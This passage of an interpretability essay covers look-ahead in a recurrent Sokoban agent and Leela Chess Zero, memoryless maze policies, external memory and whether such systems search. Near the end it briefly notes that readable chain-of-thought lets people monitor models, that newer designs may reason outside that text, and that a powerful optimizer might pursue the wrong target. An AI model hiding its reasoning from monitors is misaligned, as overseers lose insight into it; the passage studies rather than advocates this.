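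This mechanism also doesn't fully explain the gain from thinking steps. Much of that gain came from levels where the agent had to delay placing a box so that it could place the others. Choosing which box to move first means comparing effects across the whole board, but the mechanism finds routes for one box at a time. The researchers can't yet explain what determines when the network switches between boxes, and some of the unexplained channels seem to matter most on difficult levels.

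The later study fills much of the gap that the team identified in 2024 by showing how the network builds alternative routes, abandons dead ends and settles on one route. The evidence supports a limited search over routes for individual boxes, with a crude test of whether each route works, but not a search over complete solutions to a level.

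## How can a chess network look ahead in a single forward pass?

The recurrent Sokoban agent can work on a plan for several timesteps, but the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess program, has to choose each move in one forward pass. Even so, it represents moves it would make later in the game and uses them to choose its next move. It has as many layers as the maze network has convolutions, but each layer can pass information across the whole board.

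### The Leela network

Leela Chess Zero recreates AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, about thirty times as many weights as the maze network. A bot that used a slightly smaller Leela network without search reached a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

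The network is a transformer with one token for each of the 64 squares. Each square has 768 activations, and every layer updates them. The network scores a move using only the final activations at its source square, where the piece starts, and its target square, where the piece lands. The original network also received earlier positions from the game. Jenner and colleagues retrained it slightly to use only the current position, with no loss of strength, so it fits the definition of a feedforward policy.

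Leela's network learned to predict the results of tree searches that an earlier network had used to play games. This training pushed it to reproduce in one pass what a search had found by examining many positions. The maze policy, by contrast, only received a reward for reaching the cheese.

### Attention and convolution

In an attention step, each square $i$ collects a weighted average of information from all 64 squares:

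$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{64} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m=1}^{64} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $v_j$ is the information from square $j$, and $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers that the network computes from the activations at squares $i$ and $j$. The better $q_i$ matches $k_j$, the more information moves from square $j$ to square $i$. Each of Leela's layers has 24 attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own weights. A small MLP then processes each square separately.

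A rook can move seven squares, from one edge of the board to the other. A network of 3×3 convolutions needs seven layers to connect those two squares, and seven more if the line of play continues with another move of that length. A transformer can connect any two squares in one layer, so its depth limits how many successive moves it can follow, and the length of each move hardly matters.

The network can't look fifteen moves ahead with its fifteen layers, because it also has to check which pieces block the way and how the opponent could reply. Attention would also help less in a maze, where each move covers only one square, unless the network joined short stretches of path as the path-merging transformers did.

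Under the counting rules that gave 232 elementary steps for the maze network, a Leela layer takes roughly 125 steps and the whole Leela network about 1,900. These counts leave out a component that adjusts the attention weights, which would add some steps.

Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, examined a larger chess transformer and found that most of its attention heads follow the movement of one kind of piece. A knight head, for example, reads from the squares a knight's move away. The distance between two squares had little effect on how much one read from the other. They argue that convolutions are poorly suited to chess because their receptive fields are small.

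*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared a transformer with a convolutional network of almost the same size, both of which chose their moves in one forward pass.

| Network | Weights | Elo rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 191 million | 2,374 | 93.5% |
| Convolutional | 195 million | 2,096 | 82.1% |

A gap of 278 points in Elo, a rating of playing strength, means the stronger player should score about 83% of the available game points. Some of the gap may come from training, because the convolutional network was an existing one from the Leela project. Convolutions can also cross a chessboard in seven layers, so the network can represent long moves, though they take more layers than short ones.

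### Finding positions that need look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move. The first move is the one Leela has to choose, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is Leela's next move. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A player who looked only at the first move would see White losing a knight.

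They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best line for both players. They kept a puzzle only if:

- A much weaker network, with 390,000 weights, gave no more than 10% probability to any move that the player had to find.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line had one obvious continuation.

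About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%. This selection makes look-ahead easier to detect, but it limits how far the results generalise. Jenner reports in a forum post about the study, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones.

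Sacrifices were also more common in the selected puzzles. The first two moves had the same target square in 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, usually because the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. The effects described below were weaker when the two squares differed. Every puzzle had one clear best line, so the experiments couldn't test whether Leela compares several lines.

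### Changing the activations on one square

If Leela uses its third move to choose its first, activations related to the third move should affect the choice. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network stores these activations on the squares involved in that move.

To test this, they made a second version of each puzzle with one small change, such as an extra pawn. They chose changes that made Leela abandon the winning move but hardly affected the weak network, so the change mattered for a reason that simple rules would probably miss. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed version.

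They measured the effect in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the winning move. The changed square mattered most in early layers, and the first move's target square mattered most in late layers. Both results follow from the architecture. But in the middle layers, the third move's target square became unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 (of layers 0 to 14) reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%.

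For comparison, the largest effect among the 61 squares other than the changed square and the two target squares averaged only 0.55 over all puzzles. The researchers aren't sure why the opponent's reply had no comparable effect of its own.

### Heads that link future moves to the next one

Information stored on the third move's target square has to reach the squares that determine the first move. One of Leela's 360 attention heads, head 12 in layer 12, often carries it there. In 29.8% of puzzles, the head's largest attention weight was the one that moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's.

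In more than 10% of puzzles, setting that single weight to zero reduced the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5, enough to lower a 50% probability to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. In puzzles whose best line continued beyond the third move, they blocked the heads for the piece making that move from reading the move's target square. They left the link to the piece's source square intact, so the network could still represent the move. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Doing the same with heads for other pieces, or with a random square, had little effect.

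### Reading the third move

The third piece of evidence is a probe. Given the first move's target square $t_1$, the probe scores every square $y$ as a possible target for the third move:

$$\text{score}(y) = h_y^\top U^\top V\, h_{t_1}$$

Here $h_y$ and $h_{t_1}$ are the activations at the two squares, and $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices. The probe has the same form as an attention weight calculation. On puzzles outside its training set, it found the correct target square 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so what the probe itself learned can't explain most of its accuracy on the trained network.

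In Filan's interview *38.3 - Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), Jenner says the probing result would be only suggestive without the interventions. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often damaged play, but so did other changes of a similar size.

Even in the selected puzzles, the interventions sometimes had almost no effect. Jenner guesses that some look-ahead always happens but changes the move only when simpler rules don't already settle it.

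### Longer lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) repeated these experiments on the same network with lines of five and seven moves. Activations on the fifth move's target square affected the network's choice of first move in most kinds of puzzle. The seventh move, the player's fourth, seems to be near the limit of its look-ahead, because replacing activations on that move's target square had a small effect, and a probe for the move did only slightly better than a probe on a random network.

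The results depended strongly on the type of position. The fifth move had its largest effect when the opponent had just captured on the third move's target square, and almost none when it landed on the same square as the opponent's preceding move. Head 12 in layer 12 also carried information back from the fifth move, and a little from the seventh, so the network reuses part of its mechanism to look different distances ahead. This head mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in other lines.

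Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, measured what each layer contributes by skipping the later layers and reading a move from the activations so far. The resulting player's Elo rating was 993 after layer 5 and 1,117 after layer 11, but the full network reached 2,268. This fits the other experiments, in which information about the third move reaches the first move's target square at around layer 12. The middle layers may do a lot of computation that doesn't yet raise the rating, because the network scores a move using only its source and target squares.

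It isn't clear how many more layers a network needs to look one move further ahead. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that predicts what a human player of a given rating would do. With the same weights, the attention heads that mattered for certain tactical moves were on average 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper when the network imitated a player rated 2,500 than when it imitated one rated 700.

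If longer calculations needed deeper layers, the shift might be larger for longer checkmates. Relative to the shift for the best other move, it was 0.15 layers for checkmate in one, 0.10 for checkmate in two and 0.12 for checkmate in three. These values are too close to tell apart. However, the shift measures how the depth changes with skill, not how many layers each checkmate takes. Also, Maia-3 imitates people, who may recognise a common checkmate without calculating it.

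### Does Leela compare different lines?

Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves at least 30% probability each, and each move had its own clear continuation. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all the conditions. Replacing the activations on the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely.

The result suggests that future moves affect the scores of at least two candidate moves, but it doesn't show that the network compares lines directly. The probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so lowering one move's score raises the probabilities of the others even if the network scores each move separately. The search criterion doesn't require a direct comparison, though.

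Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found more evidence of separate calculations in a newer Leela network. They broke the network's activations down into simpler features, such as "this square is under attack by a rook", and recorded the 100 that most affected each of its top two moves. The two sets overlapped by 7% on average, or about 13 shared features, and by only 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move. The architecture probably causes part of this separation, because the network uses activations from different squares to score different moves.

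These calculations can go wrong even one move ahead. In one position, the network assigned a probability of only 28.8% to a move that delivered immediate checkmate, and 35.8% to a pawn capture. When Lin and colleagues removed one of the player's own pawns, which had no part in the checkmate, the checkmate's probability rose to 91.7%. They think the network had overestimated the need for defence.

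In the interview with Filan, Jenner describes an unpublished test on a few puzzles with two ways to force checkmate. Interfering with one left Leela's estimate of its winning chances high, but interfering with both lowered it. The network seemed to register that either would be enough. The team never tested this systematically.

A single forward pass evidently doesn't fully compare the legal moves, because comparing them outside the network still improves its play. Monroe and colleagues ran their transformer on the position after every legal move and chose the move with the best estimated outcome. This raised its rating from 2,374 to 2,466 and the share of puzzles it solved from 93.5% to 97.2%, but took about twenty times as much computation.

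### When look-ahead doesn't decide the move

Leela sometimes finds the winning move in an intermediate layer and then plays something else. Sandmann and colleagues call these positions forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. These positions also showed evidence of look-ahead. The third move's target square still mattered, the same attention head carried information back from it, and a probe found the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

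Most of the winning moves were checks or captures, and 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. In 68% of them, Leela replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Its late layers increasingly favoured moves that kept its own king safe and reduced the opponent's threats. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. It also failed some puzzles it had previously solved, but it gained four times as many as it lost.

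The training objective doesn't explain the failures. In these positions, the tree search used in Leela's training put 93% of its visits on the winning move, so the network would have learned to play that move if the positions had been in its training data. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that a general preference for safe play overrides the look-ahead. They haven't worked out how the network implements this preference.

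Leela also has an output that estimates the probability of winning. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move Leela chose. But each estimate requires running the network again on the new position, so this result doesn't show that the network had compared the two positions when it chose the move.

### Look-ahead or pattern recognition?

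A reader of Jenner's post argued that all the evidence could come from recognising patterns that involve several moves. In the example above, the network could learn that the knight sacrifice is good when the king is in the corner and a rook can reach h4. With more training, it would learn exceptions, such as when a bishop can block the rook's attack. Because h4 is part of this pattern, interfering with it would spoil the network's choice even if the network never worked through the moves. In that reader's view, real look-ahead is a general procedure that also works for combinations unlike any in training.

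To test this, the reader collected chess problems by human composers, which are unlike most positions in ordinary games, and kept 1,895 with exactly one winning move. Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of them. It did better on longer checkmates than on shorter ones, the opposite of what one would expect if it were calculating them. Its estimated chance of winning was about 40% when it found the right move and 30% when it didn't. The estimate fell to almost zero when the player had far fewer pieces, even if Leela had chosen the winning move. The reader concluded that deliberate calculation could not account for a substantial part of Leela's skill, although Leela might occasionally look ahead.

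Jenner replied that many of these problems were probably too hard for Leela, so it often found the first move because the move looked natural. The original study had used the weak network to try to exclude such cases. In that study's puzzles, the interventions also lowered Leela's estimated chance of winning, which suggests that the estimate had taken the winning line into account.

Jenner agreed that look-ahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of its weights to store knowledge and patterns. But Jenner saw no sharp line between pattern recognition and reasoning, because a rule about one arrangement of pieces can become more general by degrees, until it covers every checkmate by a rook and then other kinds of attack. Jenner claimed that the network represents specific future moves, and that the same attention heads use them in many different positions.

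Cruz's results support this claim, since one head handles moves at several distances, but Cruz also says the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The composed problems are evidence against a procedure that works in any position, but much weaker evidence against the structure Jenner describes, which could work well in familiar kinds of position and fail in others.

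### What the search criterion requires

| Finding | Evidence in Leela |
|---|---|
| Look-ahead along one line | Strong in selected puzzles, from interventions and probes |
| Comparison of several lines | Suggestive, from Cruz, from Lin and colleagues, and from Jenner's unpublished test |
| An explicitly represented objective | No direct evidence that it guides the choice of move |

A network can look ahead without comparing lines. Jenner's example is a network that follows one promising line and, if it turns out badly, plays a safe move without examining where that leads. In the forgotten puzzles, the late layers can reject a good line in favour of a safer move. Those layers might be evaluating the lines badly, or applying a general preference for safer moves without evaluating the lines.

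A network could also compare lines without an explicit objective. It might favor a line because it ends in a familiar kind of attack, with no representation of winning that applies to every position. Leela separately outputs an estimate of its chance of winning, but none of these experiments shows that the network uses this estimate to score candidate moves. Jenner thought it quite unlikely that Leela contains a goal that an experimenter could swap for another, though the team didn't look for one. He also says the results could not show whether Leela is trying to win or pursuing something else that usually accompanies winning.

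## Can acting over many timesteps supply the missing computation?

Leela's network chooses each move in one forward pass, but it gets another pass on its next turn. The maze network runs up to 500 times in an episode, for a total of 7,500 convolutions, or 116,000 elementary steps at the 232 per pass counted earlier. If each pass could continue where the previous one stopped, the network would have plenty of steps to trace any corridor. Whether it can depends on how much information gets from one pass to the next.

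### What one pass can leave for the next

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a network whose outputs become its later inputs as one large circuit, with a copy of the network for each pass. In Maze, the game connects the copies and passes only the mouse's position from one to the next.

Information from one forward pass can reach later passes only through the mouse's position. A 25×25 maze has 337 open squares, so the position carries at most $\log_2 337 \approx 8.4$ bits. Showing the direction of the mouse's last move in the picture would add up to two bits. By comparison, the cell state of a DRC(3,3) on a 10×10 Sokoban board holds 9,600 numbers.

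Such a small channel also limits the serial depth of the whole episode. An episode can produce only 337 different pictures, so a large enough circuit could run the network on all of them at once. It could then build a table of the probabilities that the mouse moves from each square to any other, with a mouse on the cheese staying there. Repeated squaring works on this table as it does on a table of connected squares, so nine squarings cover 512 moves. Each squaring takes ten elementary steps, one for the multiplications and nine for the sum. A circuit about 330 steps deep can calculate how likely the mouse is to reach the cheese within an episode. An episode contains 500 passes through the network, but this circuit is less than one and a half times as deep as a single pass. The same shortcut would not work for a recurrent policy, because its hidden state has far too many possible values to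 list.

### A mouse that can't remember its mistakes

A policy that always takes its most probable action can get stuck in the 7×7 maze from earlier, where the northern corridor is a ten-square dead end and the eastern one reaches the cheese in 16 moves. If the mouse goes north, it walks to the end of the corridor and steps back. The picture is now the same as when the mouse was last on that square, so the policy makes the same choice and moves it towards the dead end again. The mouse goes back and forth between the last two squares until the episode ends.

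A wrong turn anywhere else has the same effect. In a maze without loops, only one route leads to the cheese. A mouse that leaves this route has to return to the square where it left, and there it repeats the wrong choice. A deterministic policy without memory therefore reaches the cheese only if it chooses correctly at every square on the route. The first choices are usually the hardest, because the cheese is farthest away, and the mouse can't correct them by returning to those squares.

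Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, found the same failure in a much simpler task. An agent had to guess what an image showed, lost a point for each wrong guess, and kept guessing until it was right. On unfamiliar images, the trained agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated its wrong guess at every timestep. Agents that switched to random guesses after their first mistake, or tried the labels in order of confidence, did better.

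A policy without memory can avoid repeating the same wrong choice forever only by choosing at random. Ghosh and colleagues show that, for this guessing task, the best such policy picks each option with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. For example, if a mouse at a fork thinks north is 90% likely to be correct and east 10%, and a wrong choice brings it straight back to the fork, the best memoryless policy goes north 75% of the time and east 25%.

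| Rule at the fork | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| Always go north | Never succeeds in one case out of ten |
| Go north 90% of the time | 2.0 |
| Go north 75% of the time (the square-root rule) | 1.6 |
| Go north, then east if north fails (needs memory) | 1.1 |

The maze network chooses its actions at random, according to their probabilities. How much this helps depends on where the policy is wrong. If the policy gives the correct opening at the fork a 10% chance but chooses correctly everywhere else, the mouse steps into the wrong corridor and back out nine times on average, which wastes 18 moves.

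A policy that is wrong along the whole corridor does much worse. A mouse that starts at the dead end of the ten-square corridor and is equally likely to step either way takes 100 moves on average to return to the fork. If it has a 60% chance of stepping towards the dead end at each square, it takes about 630 moves, which is longer than an episode. At 90%, it takes almost a billion.

A depth-first explorer, which remembers the branches it has tried, would reach the cheese in at most 44 moves: 20 to walk the northern corridor and back, 8 for the side corridor, and 16 for the route itself. A mouse that always takes the rightmost opening needs even less memory. It only needs to know which way it is facing, which takes two bits, and it eventually visits every square of a maze without loops. The full tour of a 25×25 maze takes 672 moves, so the mouse could run out of time, but it would usually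 find the cheese earlier. This rule requires almost no serial computation and doesn't use the position of the cheese.

### What repetition does provide

Each step towards the cheese shortens the route left to work out. The strict version of flood fill, which fills from both the mouse and the cheese, can trace 26 squares in one pass. On a 48-move route, the network could trace the rest of the way after the mouse's first 22 moves. Until then it would need another rule, such as heading for the top-right corner. A rule that works only near the target can therefore succeed on a long route if something else brings the mouse close enough. This fits the finding that cheese attracts this mouse mainly at short range.

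Repetition also limits the effect of small errors. If the mouse's policy had a 5% chance of a wrong move at each of the 20 squares on a route and usually stepped straight back, these errors would add only about two moves in total.

In Sokoban, the same error rate would be far more damaging. If a level takes 20 pushes and each has a 5% chance of leaving a box stuck, the agent completes the level only 36% of the time. A Sokoban picture can carry more information between passes than a maze picture, about 25 bits for the positions of the player and four boxes. But most of that information is in the boxes' positions, and the agent can't move boxes freely to store information for later passes. It can safely change its own position, but pacing doesn't give a feedforward policy extra computing time the way it does for the recurrent agent.

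### Exploring with memory in Procgen Maze

*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) measured how much exploration helps in Maze by training agents on only 200 mazes and testing them on new ones. Reaching the cheese earns 10 points, so an average score of 6 means the agent solved 60% of the mazes. A score of 5 counts as trivial performance on the benchmark.

| Agent | Training mazes | New mazes |
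|---|---|---|
| One network without memory | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| One network with memory | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| Several networks, with a random action when they disagree | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| LEEP | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| ExpGen | 9.6 | 8.2 |

LEEP, by Ghosh and colleagues, trains four networks on overlapping sets of mazes and combines their action probabilities, so the agent acts more randomly where the networks disagree. ExpGen, by Zisselman and colleagues, uses ten networks without memory. In Maze, the agent follows them when at least six agree, and otherwise a separate exploring network takes over for a few steps.

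The exploring network has a small recurrent memory. Its reward is higher when the current picture differs from earlier ones in the episode, so it learns to visit as many squares as possible. It also learns to avoid the cheese, which would end the episode. It scored more than 90% of what always turning right would earn, and it visited every reachable square in about 70% of mazes. Without memory, it did worse in Maze for every number of training mazes tested.

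Exploration also carried over well to unfamiliar mazes. After training on 200 mazes, the explorer scored only 1.7% lower on new ones, while a network trained to reach the cheese scored 38.8% lower. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that a network can memorise the way to the cheese in each training maze, but exploration is too varied to memorise easily.

Memory alone didn't help. A network trained to reach the cheese did slightly worse on new mazes with memory than without it. In another experiment, Zisselman and colleagues hid the walls and the cheese, so a recurrent agent could see only its own position. The agent learned to solve 85% of its 128 training mazes but did no better than an untrained agent on new ones. It had apparently used its memory to work out which training maze it was in.

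Even ExpGen could get stuck in a loop if the explorer moved the mouse one square and the ten networks then agreed to move it back. To prevent this, Zisselman and colleagues made the explorer take a random number of steps each time.

The gap between 6.2 and 8.2 is the best available estimate of how much organised exploration adds to random exploration in Maze, but we can't tell from it how much of the gain comes from memory and how much from training a network to explore. The gap would probably be smaller for the cheese network, which trained on 100,000 mazes and should make fewer mistakes that need correcting.

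### Leaving marks in the environment

An agent without internal memory could store information by leaving marks that it can observe later. *Learning Policies with External Memory* added memory bits that the agent can observe and change through its actions. One bit was enough for a task that requires shuttling between a loading point and an unloading point. With enough bits, the best memoryless policy is as good as the best policy of any kind. *The act of remembering* (2020) formally defines such a memory, with its own set of writing actions.

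Later work looked for the same effect without special memory actions. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees some other observation came before it. For example, a folded page corner shows that someone once saw the page unfolded. The paper proves that if a history contains an artifact, at least one earlier observation can be left out without losing information about what comes next.

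By this definition, the mouse's position in a maze without loops is already an artifact. The mouse always starts in the bottom-left corner, so its position shows that it has passed through every square on the only path there. But the position doesn't show which side branches the mouse has entered and left, which a depth-first explorer has to remember. A visible trail would record this, because the picture could then hold up to one bit for each of the 337 open squares.

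Martin and colleagues tested how trails affect agents that have to find a goal in a 13×13 grid without inner walls. The agents saw only the nine squares around them. The simplest agents computed the value of each action as a weighted sum of the pixels. When a shortest path to the goal was visible, an agent with 16 weights per action earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. Without a path, these agents needed at least 256 weights to reach the goal at all.

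In another experiment, the agent left its own trail, which gradually faded. An agent with 256 weights and a trail did at least as well as a larger agent without one. The evidence was weaker at 400 weights, and neural-network agents couldn't learn this version of the task. The agents received no reward for leaving or following trails.

These results show that visible paths can reduce the number of weights an agent needs, but they don't test whether an agent uses its trail to avoid branches it has already tried. Procgen Maze has no trails, so its mouse can't do this.

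### Written reasoning

Language models have a much larger external memory, because a model that writes out its reasoning rereads all of it before producing each new token. In the mixture-of-experts model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues examined, a token is one of 151,936 possibilities, so each one can carry about 17 bits. Every token also stays in the text, whereas each new mouse position replaces the last. Long serial calculations in a standard transformer have to go through this text, which is why people who monitor a model can learn something from reading it. Models can do some tasks without writing out their reasoning, and Gould, Ward and colleagues tested frontier models this way on more than 30,000 questions. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they measured the results by how long a person typically takes on tasks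 that a model gets right half the time. Newer designs may depend less on the text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual written sequence.

### Does the whole loop count as search?

A mouse that walks into one branch, finds no cheese, and comes back to try another is searching in the everyday sense. Hubinger and colleagues proposed a narrower definition, which requires a system to be "internally searching", regardless of how it behaves.

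Demski's *Selection vs Control*, written in response to that definition, distinguishes two kinds of optimization. In selection, a process generates many options, gets feedback on each, and outputs one. Trying a poor option does little harm because only the final choice matters. In control, a system follows a single path through the world, and every action counts. Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which may predict where its target is going but still steer by a formula, without comparing alternatives. A chess program does both, since it controls a real game by selecting among simulated ones.

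Acting in Maze resembles selection in some ways. The mouse can walk back from a wrong branch, visiting one branch doesn't change the others, and wasted steps do it little harm. In Sokoban, a bad push can be irreversible, so trying out moves on the board is control.

The argument for treating the policy and environment together as doing the search is that the boundary around the network seems arbitrary. A recurrent policy's hidden state is also an output that becomes an input at the next timestep. If the policy stored the same record as marks on the maze floor, the calculation would be the same, so it would be odd to say it was no longer a search. Martin and colleagues draw on a similar view in philosophy, that the environment can serve as part of an agent's memory.

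One argument against counting an agent that tries routes in the world as searching is that too many things would then qualify. Water poured into a maze enters every branch and eventually reaches the exit, but it has no represented target and evaluates nothing. Another argument is that trying routes in the world lacks an important benefit of internal search, which lets an agent compare plans before acting and reject a disastrous one without carrying it out.

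Counting the maze as part of the system doesn't make the maze policy a search. The policy and the maze together keep no record of which branches the mouse has tried or what it found there, so they can't compare branches. The mouse walks until it reaches the cheese. The case for search would be stronger for an agent that left a trail or had an internal memory, although a depth-first explorer also takes the first route that works without scoring the alternatives.

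Demski thinks it isn't obvious that "optimizer" should cover only selection. A powerful controller could pursue the wrong target very effectively without any internal search. Demski expects, with little confidence, that such a controller would not deceive people through explicit planning.
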